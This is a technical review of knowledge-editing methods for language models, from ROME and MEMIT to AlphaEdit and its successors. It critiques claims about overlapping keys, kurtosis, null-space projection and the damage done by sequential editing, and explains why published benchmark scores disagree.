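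The overlaps average about zero and most lie very close to it, but a few are large, so the distribution has a tall, narrow peak and long tails. The peak is narrower in larger models. For Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, Hu and colleagues also calculated the angles between keys in the last layer. In whitened space the angles cluster around 90 degrees, which they take as a sign that models tend to store facts in orthogonal directions and fall short only because they run out of room. The angles between the raw keys show no such tendency, though measurements from 2026 that use raw cosines give a different picture for keys of different subjects.

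Whitening alone would produce most of that cluster. It evens out how heavily the sampled keys use each direction, so the squared whitened cosine between any one key and the sampled keys averages about 1/m, where m is the number of entries in a key, provided the whitened lengths are similar. Llama-3-8B has keys with 14,336 entries, so a typical angle would be within about half a degree of 90 degrees however the model arranged its facts. Subject keys are not typical tokens, and how far they depart from this pattern depends on the model, so the evidence about how a model stores facts is in the angles far from 90 degrees.

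### Seven pairs at the top of every list

Hu and colleagues list the twenty largest overlaps in layer 0, the first layer, for each of four models. The same seven pairs of facts dominate all four lists. Each cell in the table below gives the overlap from the first subject to the second, then the reverse.

| Pair of subjects | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
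| University of Washington, in two facts | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Vladimir Mayakovsky, Vladimir Bukovsky | 0.98, 0.87 | 0.95, 0.97 | 0.94, 0.95 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Patrick Rambaud, Pierre Trabaud | 0.97, 0.90 | 0.97, 0.96 | 0.96, 0.97 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Mac OS X 10.1, Windows 8.1 | 0.94, 0.82 | 0.86, 0.75 | 0.87, 0.71 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Independent State of Croatia, Croatia | 0.93, 0.92 | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.98, 0.98 | 1.00, 1.00 |
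| Kingdom of Afghanistan, Afghanistan | 0.86, 0.85 | 0.92, 0.86 | 0.97, 0.98 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov, Nikolay Nekrasov | 0.74, 0.73 | 0.68, 0.73 | 0.90, 0.83 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Largest overlap in any other pair | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

In GPT-J, fourteen entries equal 1.00 and the next largest is 0.13.

Hu and colleagues argue that the same pairs recur in models with different architectures and training texts because the facts in each pair are closely related in meaning. For example, Mayakovsky and Bukovsky are both native speakers of Russian, and Hu and colleagues predict that editing a model to make French the native language of one would do the same to the other. They call the pairing of Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 "fascinating" because different companies make them. They interpret the drop from 1.00 to 0.13 as a sign that larger models can distinguish more finely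 grained facts.

A simpler explanation is that the subjects in each pair end in the same token, and the last token alone determines the key in layer 0 of GPT-J.

The names "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" end in the same token, "1", in all four models in the table. The models split text into tokens identically, since Hugging Face lists GPT-J as using the same tokenizer as GPT-2. This tokenizer first splits text into runs of letters, runs of digits and runs of other symbols, each with the space before it if there is one, using a pattern given in Texar-PyTorch's *Source code for texar.torch.data.tokenizers.gpt2_tokenizer*. The pattern splits "Windows 8.1" into "Windows", " 8", "." and "1", and "Mac OS X 10.1" into "Mac", " OS", " X", " 10", "." and "1". The final "1" is a single character, so it can't be split further.

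The same rule accounts for three more pairs, in which both names end in the same whole word (Washington, Croatia or Afghanistan). The rule is not enough for the three pairs of surnames, because the tokenizer breaks a long name such as "Mayakovsky" into fragments from a learned list. The spellings would allow each pair to share a last fragment, such as "ovsky", "aud" or "ov".

The MLP in GPT-J's layer 0 reads only the representation of the current token, so it receives no information about the preceding words or the token's position. This is because GPT-J runs each layer's attention and MLP in parallel on the same input and adds the results. It also handles positions with rotary embedding, which acts inside attention and adds nothing to the hidden state. In GPT-2, according to Meng and colleagues, attention runs first and the MLP reads its result, together with a hidden state that includes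 the token's position. *GPT NeoX 20B*, a paper on a larger model with the same design as GPT-J, attributes the choice of parallel layers to efficiency and cites a 15% gain in training throughput.

Two subjects with the same last token then have the same key in that layer, so their overlap is exactly 1 in both directions whatever C is. Conversely, if both overlaps in a pair are 1.00, the whitened keys coincide to the precision of the list, because the product of the two overlaps is the squared whitened cosine. Different tokens have different representations, so the surnames almost certainly share a last fragment too.

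The next entries on GPT-J's list fit this explanation. "Windows 2000" and "Honda S2000" have an overlap of 0.13, although both end in 2000. According to the documentation of MindFormers, another software library, this tokenizer treats a space as part of the token that follows it, so "Windows 2000" ends in " 2000" with a space and "Honda S2000" ends in "2000" without one. "Final Fantasy X" and "Honda CBX", at 0.12 and 0.10, differ in the same way. When the last tokens differ, even by only a space, the overlap drops to about 0.1.

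In the GPT-2 models, the first layer's attention and the added position embeddings let two keys with the same last token differ, so most of these overlaps are a little below 1. The two University of Washington facts have an overlap of exactly 1.00 because both prompts begin with the subject, which gives them the same key in every layer of all eleven models. This pair is one subject counted twice, so an overlap of 1 is desirable for editing.

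Attention also explains overlaps in the GPT-2 models between names that do not share a last token. In GPT-2 Small, an edit to Windows 95 would pass on 61% of its residual to Windows 2000. Both names begin with "Windows", which GPT-2's first MLP can use but GPT-J's cannot, so a shared first word cannot raise the overlap in GPT-J's first MLP. This weakens the claim that GPT-J makes finer distinctions because it is larger. GPT-J's first layer does not distinguish Mayakovsky from Bukovsky at all, and it separates the Windows versions only by their numbers.

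Interference can be asymmetric. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, an edit to Internet Explorer 5 would pass on 94% of its residual to Internet Explorer 6. The reverse overlap is not among the top twenty listed, so it is at most 0.53. The whitened key for version 6 must therefore be at least a third longer than the one for version 5.

As Hu and colleagues say, an edit to Mayakovsky in GPT-J's layer 0 would also affect Bukovsky. It would affect every other occurrence of the same last token too, including in the names of people who have nothing to do with Russia. Similarly, an edit to Mac OS X 10.1 in that layer would change the layer's output at every "1" that has no space before it, in any text. Editors have good reason to avoid layer 0. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at every layer of GPT-2 XL, the new fact carried over to rewordings best after edits to the middle layers, with a peak at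 layer 18. By the middle layers, attention has had time to bring in the rest of the name, so the keys for the two names can become less similar. The lists of pairs with the largest overlap cover only layer 0, so they don't show how similar the keys are in the layers that people edit.

### Kurtosis as a measure of overlap

Hu and colleagues compared models and layers by kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from a few extreme values. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Any bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, whatever its width. A distribution with a narrow peak and a few distant values has a much higher kurtosis.

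They calculated it for every layer of eight models in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families and took a higher value to mean weaker overlap. By this interpretation, overlap weakens as models grow, which they call a scaling law. They propose this as an explanation for why larger models are more capable and suggest trying edits on larger models with sparser architectures. Overlap also appears weaker in early layers than in late ones, and in GPT-2 and Pythia than in Llama-2.

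Kurtosis does not depend on the scale of the overlaps. If every overlap were ten times larger, each edit would do ten times as much damage at other keys, but the kurtosis would be the same.

Kurtosis is also extremely sensitive to a few large entries. If the 16,256 overlaps in a layer followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, their kurtosis would be 3. Replacing fourteen of them with 1.00, as in GPT-J's first layer, would raise it to about 930. Under the rule that higher kurtosis means weaker superposition, the matrix with fourteen complete overlaps would be rated far better than the one without them.

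To calculate how completely overlapping keys affect the scaling law, we assume that unrelated keys overlap about as much as random directions do, with a spread of 1/√m, and that the sample contains a fixed number of completely overlapping pairs. Two entries of 1 represent the University of Washington pair alone, and fourteen represent all seven pairs.

| Model | Entries in a key (m) | Kurtosis, no entries of 1 | Kurtosis, two entries of 1 | Kurtosis, fourteen entries of 1 |
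|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3,072 | 3 | 610 | 610 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4,096 | 3 | 910 | 700 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5,120 | 3 | 1,210 | 770 |
| GPT-J | 16,384 | 3 | 3,630 | 1,010 |

With any fixed number of duplicates in the sample, kurtosis rises with model size. The typical overlap falls from one row to the next only because larger models' keys have more dimensions, as it would for vectors pointing in random directions. A rise in measured kurtosis is therefore not evidence that larger models arrange their facts more carefully. Kurtosis also does not reliably track overlap. GPT-2 Small's kurtosis is the same with two complete overlaps as with fourteen, although the total squared overlap is 2.6 times as large with fourteen. In every row, the sample with no duplicates has the least overlap but the worst kurtosis score.

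The squares of the twenty largest overlaps in the published lists add up to 13.9 in GPT-2 Small, 13.8 in GPT-2 Medium, 13.5 in GPT-2 Large and 14.1 in GPT-J. Among these largest overlaps, where interference would be worst, the first-layer total hardly changes between the smallest model and the largest. There is some evidence of a real decline further down the lists. The twentieth-largest overlap falls from 0.61 in GPT-2 Small to 0.53 in Medium and 0.35 in Large, and these three models share an architecture and a tokenizer. It falls to 0.07 in GPT-J, but that model's parallel design accounts for an unknown part of the drop.

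The same problem affects the comparison between families. How many of the 128 subjects share a last token depends on the tokenizer, and Llama-2 uses a different one from GPT-2. The Pythia models, like GPT-J, run attention and the MLP in parallel, so subjects with the same last token have identical keys in the first layer. Llama-2 runs them in sequence. Lower kurtosis in Llama-2 could reflect any of these differences, so it doesn't establish that the architecture causes more overlap between facts.

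The University of Washington contributes two entries of 1 in every layer, which set a minimum for the average fourth power. Given that minimum, a kurtosis of 1,000 requires a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.019, and a kurtosis of 100 requires at least 0.033. A low kurtosis in this sample therefore implies substantial overlap, and Hu and colleagues are probably right that the last layers have plenty. They explain this by saying that early layers handle common, shallow features of the text, while late layers handle rarer features of meaning, which networks pack more tightly. Another possibility is that the keys of related subjects, such as the seven Microsoft products, have more in common by the late layers. The minimum does not support the claim that a high kurtosis in the early layers means weak overlap.

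The sample size matters here as well. In the plots that Hu and colleagues give for samples of 16 to 128 facts, the shape of the distribution settles quickly near zero but not in the far tail. If 128 facts contain seven pairs of near-duplicates, a random 16 of them contain 0.1 such pairs on average, so most samples of that size would have none and a kurtosis of a different order of magnitude. A second draw of 128 facts could have three such pairs or fifteen. A more useful summary would have been the root-mean-square overlap next to 1/√m, with duplicate subjects removed, or a count of the overlaps above a threshold such as 0.1.

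### The forgetting test

The derivation and the measurements concern the output of one matrix, so Hu and colleagues ran one editing experiment to see how a model's answers change. They split their data into facts to edit and unrelated facts to monitor, then applied ROME edits to GPT-J one after another. As the edits accumulated, the probability that the model gave to the correct answers for the unrelated facts fell progressively. They continued until the model had forgotten these facts.

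The decline is real and agrees with the steady loss of accuracy on neighbouring facts that Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli also saw in 2024. But almost any account of how sequential editing fails predicts such a decline. The model would also lose unrelated facts if the edits damaged its general ability to process text, or if a few bad edits did most of the harm. The experiment was also almost certain to end this way because the editing continued until the facts were gone.

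The overlap account makes a more specific prediction, that the model will first forget the facts whose keys' outputs shift most. The predicted shift for each monitored fact is the sum of p times δ over all the edits so far. Hu and colleagues could have calculated these shifts before checking which facts the model forgot first, because they knew how to measure the keys that give p, and ROME calculates δ when making each edit. They report no such comparison. They also did not run a control in which the edited facts were chosen to overlap little with the monitored ones, which should have slowed the forgetting if overlap was the cause.

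## 2024 to 2026: placing edits in little-used directions of key space

If overlapping keys cause much of the damage in sequential editing, one remedy is to write new facts only along directions that existing keys hardly use. The row vector in a closed-form update determines how much the edit changes the output for each key, so the output for a key at right angles to the row does not change. ROME's formula already favours little-used directions, and in late 2024 researchers began to make this a strict constraint. The most influential of their methods, AlphaEdit, included a proof that editing leaves existing facts unchanged.

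The proof requires directions in key space that no existing key uses. Real models have directions that keys use very little, but tests in 2026 found none that are completely unused. Much of AlphaEdit's success came from other parts of its formula.

### O-Edit separates the written values

*O-Edit* (Cai and Cao, 2024) adapts ROME and MEMIT to make each new update orthogonal to the earlier ones and to the changes that further training on Wikipedia text would cause. After each edit, it extracts the main directions of the accumulated weight change, then penalises any new value whose update lines up with them. A variant called O-Edit+ subtracts the overlapping part of the update afterwards.

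This constraint acts on values, not keys, despite the similar vocabulary. Two single-fact updates can be written as δ₁u₁ᵀ and δ₂u₂ᵀ, where the δ's are the residuals and the u's are the rows. Cai and Cao require the transpose of the first times the second, which equals (δ₁·δ₂)u₁u₂ᵀ, to be zero. This holds when the residuals are orthogonal, whatever the rows are. The overlap coefficient p between the two keys stays the same, so the second edit still changes the output at the first key by pδ₂. That change is now orthogonal to δ₁, so it no longer directly weakens or strengthens the first edit.

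Keeping each new residual orthogonal to the earlier ones helps because written values can overlap even when keys do not. But each edit adds one direction to the protected set, and hidden states have only 4,096 entries in the two models Cai and Cao tested, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. After at most 4,096 edits, no new residual can be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Cai and Cao reported results 4.2 times better on average than existing methods, but those methods were failing badly. ROME's efficacy on Mistral-7B, for example, fell from 72% after 200 edits to 28% after 1,000.

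### AlphaEdit, step by step

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, put the constraint on keys. Their method works as follows:

1. Sample 100,000 keys from Wikipedia text as a stand-in for everything the layer stores, and make them the columns of a matrix K₀.
2. Compute K₀K₀ᵀ, which is the second-moment matrix C, and find its eigenvectors. These are m mutually orthogonal directions in key space. Each has an eigenvalue that measures how heavily the sampled keys use it, and an eigenvalue of zero means that no sampled key has any component along it.
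3. Discard the directions with eigenvalues above a threshold. The threshold is 0.01 in the paper and 0.02 in the released code, according to Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*.
4. Build a projector P from the remaining directions. Multiplying a key by P removes its components along the discarded directions and keeps the rest.
5. Solve the least-squares problem for the new facts with an update that acts only on projected keys. Add one penalty on the size of the update and another on any change at K_p, the keys of earlier edits.

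With K₁ for the new keys and R for their residuals, the solution is

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹.

The update drops MEMIT's penalty on changes at K₀ because P is meant to make it unnecessary. If the remaining directions are the null space of K₀K₀ᵀ (the directions with eigenvalue zero), then PK₀ = 0 and the update changes nothing at any sampled key. Fang and colleagues conclude that the model's stored knowledge stays intact however many edits follow. P doesn't depend on the new facts, so an editor computes it once per layer and can add it to existing methods with a single line of code.

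For a single new key k, the formula simplifies to

Δ = δ(Pk)ᵀ / (β + |Pk|²),

where β is the weight on the size penalty, 1 in the formula above. The edit writes a fraction |Pk|² / (β + |Pk|²) of its residual, and another key k_j receives (Pk·k_j) / (β + |Pk|²) of it.

A two-dimensional example shows when the projection works and when it fails. If the stored keys all lie along the first axis, as (5, 0) does, and the edited key is (3, 1), the projector keeps only the second axis, and the row is (0, 1) when β is negligible. The edited key then receives the whole residual and (5, 0) receives none of it. Using the raw key as the row would have written 1.5 times the residual at (5, 0). The projection fails if the memory also stores (5, 0.2) and the edited key is (3, 0.1), which has only a small component along the second axis. To write the whole residual, the row must be (0, 10), and (5, 0.2) then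 receives twice the residual. With β = 1, the method writes only about 1% of the residual, which avoids this damage but makes the edit fail.

*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* makes the same point about AlphaEdit in general, that projection can weaken an edit, particularly when the edited key has a large component in the heavily used directions.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to each of three models, in batches of 100, and tested all the edits at the end. The scores are percentages.

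| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | No edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | No edit | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | No edit | 22.2 | 24.3 | 78.5 |
| | MEMIT | 94.7 | 85.8 | 60.5 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 94.0 | 66.4 |

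AlphaEdit did better than the other methods on every measure. Llama-3-8B kept its scores on six general language tasks through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, while the other methods brought those scores close to zero. In one example, an edit places Lower Assam, a region of India, in Romania. After MEMIT's edits, the model continued a prompt about travelling there by repeating the word "Romania", while after AlphaEdit's it described a flight to Bucharest.

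The specificity scores do not fit the proof, though. AlphaEdit lowered scores on neighbouring facts by nearly 22 points in Llama-3-8B, 12 in GPT-2 XL and almost 8 in GPT-J. If the method had preserved everything the layer stored, those losses would have been close to zero.

### No direction is entirely unused

Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, a paper for the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI, explained why the guarantee fails. In practice K₀K₀ᵀ has full rank, so all its eigenvalues are positive and every direction in key space overlaps with at least one sampled key. The true null space contains only the zero vector, so an edit confined to it would change nothing. Fang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, which is why they use a threshold. But the proof holds only for eigenvalues of exactly zero, so it doesn't cover the other directions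 that the threshold lets through. Later methods have the same problem. *EvoEdit* (2025), for example, describes its projector as approximate.

Liu and colleagues then measured the gap as knowledge leakage, the size of the total change in output over the sampled keys. ROME's formula minimises the same quantity for one exact edit. Over 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage was above zero from the start and kept growing. It was often larger than that of MEMIT, which does not guarantee exact preservation.

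### A few dominant directions and a long tail

In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined AlphaEdit's projector, P. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only a few dozen of the 14,336 directions in key space have eigenvalues above AlphaEdit's default threshold, so P discards well under 1% of directions. Drawn as a matrix, P is almost indistinguishable from the identity, with ones on the diagonal and values close to zero elsewhere. The same was true in every layer they edited and in Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo-3-7B.

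Removing the projector and leaving the rest of the formula alone hardly changed efficacy, generality or specificity over most of the tested range of the size penalty β. The size penalty mattered far more. With β at 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and the scores collapsed. From 0.001 upwards the updates stayed bounded, and between 0.001 and 1 the average of the three scores varied by less than two points on each model.

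An ablation by Yang and colleagues of their own method, FisherEdit, supports this. FisherEdit drops the projector and penalises each change to a weight according to how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. The ablation replaced these sensitivities with a uniform penalty, leaving only a penalty on the size of the weight changes and protection for earlier edits. After about 1,000 edits, this version averaged 87.7 over the three scores, the same as AlphaEdit.

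A lower threshold strengthens a weak projector by making P remove more directions. When Yang and colleagues lowered it, specificity rose but efficacy and generality fell sharply. New keys also use the directions that old keys use, so removing those directions takes away part of what the edit needs.

Sugawara and Okada found a similar tradeoff in GPT-2 XL while studying how several institutions could merge their edits into one model. Ten clients made 500 MEMIT edits each, and a server combined the updates. Projecting the combined update onto AlphaEdit's "free" directions raised specificity from 64.3% to 71.9% but lowered efficacy from 90.8% to 82.5%. This projection came after MEMIT had solved its least-squares problem, so nothing compensated for the part it removed. AlphaEdit projects the keys before solving, so the remaining directions can compensate.

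Without any projection, MEMIT's update had only 26.6% of its norm, or about 7% of its squared norm, in the directions that AlphaEdit forbids. MEMIT's penalty on C had already kept most of the update out of those directions. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) argues that the keys of new facts already lie in little-used directions, which would make projection redundant.

Liu and colleagues found that no direction is free, while Yang and colleagues found that AlphaEdit treats almost all directions as free. Both results follow from the spectrum of C, the list of its eigenvalues in order of size. A few dozen directions have large eigenvalues, and the thousands of others have eigenvalues that are small but never zero. AlphaEdit's threshold excludes only those few dozen directions and treats all the others as empty.

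### Why AlphaEdit can leak more than MEMIT

The spectrum also explains how AlphaEdit, a method built for preservation, can disturb more than MEMIT does. MEMIT penalizes the use of a direction in proportion to its eigenvalue. It multiplies the average of kkᵀ by 15,000, so the penalty is 300 for a direction with an average eigenvalue of 0.02 and 1.5 for one with 0.0001. AlphaEdit blocks directions with eigenvalues above the threshold and applies the same penalty, β, to all the others. Liu and colleagues and Sugawara and Okada both set β to 10, following AlphaEdit's released settings.

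If AlphaEdit's threshold applies to the same average matrix, the two methods penalize changes equally at an eigenvalue of about 0.0007. Between that point and the threshold of 0.02, AlphaEdit's penalty is smaller than MEMIT's by a factor of up to 30, so it protects these moderately used directions less than the method it was meant to improve on. With P close to the identity, AlphaEdit is nearly MEMIT with C replaced by a multiple of the identity matrix.

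The same assumption gives a ceiling on the leakage from one edit. The root-mean-square change at the sampled keys is at most √0.02 times the length of the row, which never exceeds 0.158 when β = 10. The change at a typical Wikipedia token is therefore at most 2.2% of the residual, which is probably harmless. But 2,000 edits that each caused this much change would add up to about one full residual if the changes pointed in unrelated directions, because random changes grow with the square root of their number, or 45 residuals if they pointed the same way. Actual leakage should be well under this ceiling because most directions in the tail have eigenvalues far below the threshold, but it can still become serious after thousands of edits.

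### How much room key space has

Counting the directions below the threshold can overstate how much of key space is free. By that count, more than 99% of Llama-3-8B's key space is free, and a model could absorb thousands of new facts without affecting an old one. But each eigenvalue is the average squared component of the sampled keys along a direction, so it can be small even if a few keys have large components there. For example, an average of 0.01 over 100,000 keys means the squared components sum to 1,000. Every key could have a tiny component, or 40 keys could each have a component of 5 and the rest none. In the second case, the direction is important for those 40 subjects.

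The keys of the rare names in CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts can therefore lie mostly in the tail. This would explain why AlphaEdit loses specificity on Llama-3-8B while its scores on general language tasks, which depend more on common keys, stay steady.

Choosing better directions also cannot reduce the disturbance below the minimum derived earlier for exact edits. A method that writes the full residual can only shift the disturbance onto keys that matter less.

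*Moir* (2026) shows that ROME's constrained problem, MEMIT's penalty and AlphaEdit's projection all depend on existing knowledge only through C, so the choice of sample text determines what they protect. None of them accounts for how strongly the rest of the model reacts to a change in the layer's output. FisherEdit does, and on Llama-3-8B-Instruct its sensitivities raised specificity to 75.7%, compared with 72.2% for the uniform penalty, a modest but useful gain.

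### Remembering earlier edits

Besides the projector and the size penalty, AlphaEdit adds the term K_pK_pᵀ, which penalises changes at the keys of earlier edits. Liu and colleagues call methods with such a term history-aware. In their tests, after 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the version with the term had an efficacy of 95.6% and the version without it had zero.

The term in the formula that protects earlier edits unsurprisingly helps a model remember them, but Liu and colleagues were more interested in why it also protects general abilities, which it does not explicitly cover. They explain this by its effect on the size of the total weight change. Without the term, each edit ignores the directions that earlier edits have used, so overlapping updates accumulate along the same directions. With it, each new update moves towards the part of its key that earlier edits have not used. The total grows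 slowly when updates are nearly orthogonal, because their squared sizes add, whereas the sizes of parallel updates add in full.

They proved that the total weight change is always smaller with the history term, assuming that no two updates in the sequence point against each other. The theorem doesn't by itself show that a smaller change does less harm, but their experiments partly address this. Doubling MEMIT's weight on C, replacing the earlier edits' keys with those of random subjects, and zeroing the small entries of each update all reduced the total change somewhat, but they markedly worsened editing performance. Protecting the keys of actual earlier edits did not cause this loss in performance.

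BetaEdit combines three protections. It restores MEMIT's penalty on K₀, which AlphaEdit had dropped, and keeps the history term. It also builds the projector from the keys of earlier edits as well as the Wikipedia keys, and recomputes it every 1,000 edits.

### Results at 5,000 and 10,000 edits

Liu and colleagues then edited up to 10,000 facts, one at a time, and used the history term with every method in the table below. The table shows efficacy (the percentage of edits for which the new answer is the model's top prediction) on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

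| Method | CounterFact, 300 edits | CounterFact, 5,000 | CounterFact, 10,000 | zsRE, 5,000 | zsRE, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMET | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 99.3 | 87.1 | 0 | 97.0 | 93.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 0 | 0 | 84.2 | 0 |
| BetaEdit | 96.8 | 89.0 | 73.2 | 97.4 | 96.6 |

On this model, MEMIT with a memory of its edits outlasted AlphaEdit on both datasets, as comparing their penalties would predict. EMMET, which requires exact recall, failed first. On GPT-J, however, AlphaEdit still had an efficacy of 82.6% after 10,000 CounterFact edits, against 27.2% for MEMIT, so a hard limit on the dominant directions can help in some models.

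Both of BetaEdit's additions were necessary on Llama-3-8B. Liu and colleagues found that efficacy on CounterFact was zero by 5,000 edits if they left out either the penalty on K₀ or the earlier edits' keys in the projector. On GPT-J, leaving out either one lowered efficacy by no more than five points. Even with both, specificity on Llama-3-8B fell from 21.8% before editing to 10.2% by 10,000 edits, so the model had lost more than half of the neighbouring facts it used to get right.

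### Why the published scores disagree

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the method with its original code. At 2,000 edits they matched the published efficacy, generality and specificity closely on all three original models. At 5,000 edits on Llama-3-8B, efficacy was 49.0%. Set beside the other results, the numbers look incompatible:

| Study | Edits | Facts per batch | An edit succeeds if | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
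|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 975 | 100 | the new answer is more probable than the old | 48.0 | 99.8 |
| Fang and colleagues | 2,000 | 100 | the new answer is more probable than the old | 65.7 | 98.9 |
| Suresh and Hariharan | 5,000 | 100 | the new answer is more probable than the old | not tested | 49.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | 5,000 | 1 | the new answer is the top prediction | 87.1 | 0 |

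All four rows give efficacy on CounterFact for Llama-3-8B or its instruction-tuned version. Much of the disagreement between them comes from how efficacy is scored. A ruined model chooses between two answers more or less at random, so it scores about 50% when the test compares two probabilities and zero when the answer has to be the top prediction. The 49.0% and the 0 in the last two rows therefore both show that AlphaEdit has ruined the model by 5,000 edits. MEMIT's 48.0% in the first row is also a complete failure.

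Specificity scores depend on the scoring rule. The unedited Llama-3 model scores 89.5% in Fang and colleagues' test, which compares two answers, and about 22% in Liu and colleagues' test, which requires the correct answer to come first. A ten-point drop in one test is therefore not comparable to a ten-point drop in the other.

The history term, which accounts for earlier edits, probably explains the differences in the MEMIT column. Liu and colleagues included the term in MEMIT, which reached 87.1% under the stricter rule after more edits than in any other row. Fang and colleagues print a version of MEMIT's formula that includes the term, but a score of 65.7% after 2,000 edits suggests that they ran MEMIT without it. If so, much of the improvement they attribute to the projector came from the history term. Sugawara and Okada avoid this problem because they edited 5,000 facts in GPT-2 XL in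 a single round, so there were no earlier edits to account for. AlphaEdit's efficacy was 97.1% and MEMIT's was 90.8%, while their specificity was the same to within 0.01 points.

Batch size also matters because the least-squares solution fits all the new facts in a batch together, which can resolve conflicts between their keys. Making 5,000 edits one at a time requires 5,000 separate solutions, each with some leakage, while batches of 100 require only 50. Yang and colleagues also wrapped their prompts in the chat format that instruction-tuned models expect, which changes the keys.

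In Suresh and Hariharan's tests, all four models scored between 48% and 49% at 5,000 edits, but at 10,000 GPT-J was back at 97.8% and Llama-3-8B at 69.4%. This is puzzling, because a damaged model should not recover as editing continues. Liu and colleagues, using the harder batch size and the stricter rule, measured 95.9% for GPT-J at 5,000 edits. A fault in Suresh and Hariharan's 5,000-edit runs or their evaluation seems more likely than a real collapse and recovery, and they leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is an artefact. For Llama-3-8B, other tests confirm the damage. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, started above 0.8, fell sharply after about 5,000 edits and ended below 0.1. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones, also fell after about 5,000 edits.

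They could not reproduce the published measures of text quality, even at 2,000 edits. They traced part of the discrepancy to a probable bug in the text-generation code. After they replaced that code, the unedited models wrote normally, but the edited ones still produced incoherent text. An edit can evidently make the right answer more probable than the wrong one in a model that no longer writes well, so an efficacy of 99% is little evidence that the model is still usable.

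AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, but these failures provide little evidence about overlap. Even before editing, Phi-3 barely distinguished true answers from false ones in the test, which suggests a mismatch between the code and the model. Gemma-2 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the hidden state, which may invalidate the assumption that the matrix's output reaches the hidden state unchanged.

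### Reading the key at a word that many prompts share

Most comparisons in this line of work change only the formula, but Liu and colleagues also tested the same formulas with different keys. Editors normally read the key at the last token of the subject, which differs from fact to fact. They instead read it at the last token of the whole prompt, which is often a common word such as "is", so many edits have very similar keys even when their subjects differ. The table shows efficacy on Llama-3-8B, in percent.

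| Where the key is read | History term | 300 edits | 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | No | 26.3 | 0 |
| Last token of the prompt | Yes | 54.7 | 0 |
| Last token of the subject | No | 79.7 | 0 |
| Last token of the subject | Yes | 96.8 | 95.6 |

The history term helps in both places, but it can't prevent a collapse at the end of the prompt. If two edits have nearly the same key and need different values, protecting the first blocks the second. No projector can help either, since the other edits share any direction that separates the new key from Wikipedia's keys.

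This is some of the best evidence that overlap between edits does harm, because the damage came much faster when the keys were more alike. But moving the key also moves the edit to a different place in the model's computation, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of overlap. Liu and colleagues edited layers 4 to 8, where the last token of the prompt may not yet carry much information about the subject, so some of these edits might have failed even with well-separated keys.

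Liu and colleagues identify a second case in which the history term stops working. When several edits have the same subject, their keys also coincide at the subject's last token.

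## 2025 and 2026: same subject, new wording, other languages

When a footballer changes clubs, an editor may have to update the player's team, league and home city together. In sentences that begin with the player's name, those facts share one key, so the overlap coefficient p between them is 1 and the edits interfere with each other. But an edit should also carry over to rewordings and translations of the same fact, which requires a high p between their keys.

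### Two facts about one subject

CounterFact can barely test how edits to the same subject compete, because it averages 1.1 records per subject. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduced S²RKE, a benchmark with 22,064 records about 4,503 subjects, or 4.9 each. For *Double Xposure*, a 2012 film directed by Li Yu, the records move the film from China to Głogów County in Poland, change its year to 1910 and lengthen it from 6,300 seconds to 7,200.

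One comparison tested six editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2 7B, using either edits that all had the same subject or edits that each had a different one. The closed-form methods (ROME, MEMIT and a MEMIT variant called PMET) did much worse when the subject was the same. Fine-tuning and the two remaining methods, which don't solve for a value at a key, performed about the same in both conditions. They were also less effective to begin with, so their performance had less room to drop.

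In a trial with MEMIT on GPT-J, efficacy and generality fell as the number of facts per subject rose from one to three, while scores on neighbouring facts about other subjects and a measure of text quality did not change. When the first and last edits in a sequence had the same subject, the first one scored much lower afterwards than when their subjects differed. Duan and colleagues then made two MEMIT edits to GPT-J and compared the keys. When both edits had the same subject, the raw cosine between the keys was close to 1 and the first edit succeeded far less often than when the subjects differed. This happened whether they made the edits in turn or in one batch.

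The algebra gives a different reason for each case. Suppose an editor changes the location of *Double Xposure* to Głogów County and then its year to 1910. The search for the second value must find one that makes the model answer 1910, and it includes a term that protects the model's general description of the film. No term protects the film's new location, so the value for 1910 can replace the value for Głogów County. The history term stops working in this case, as Liu and colleagues noted.

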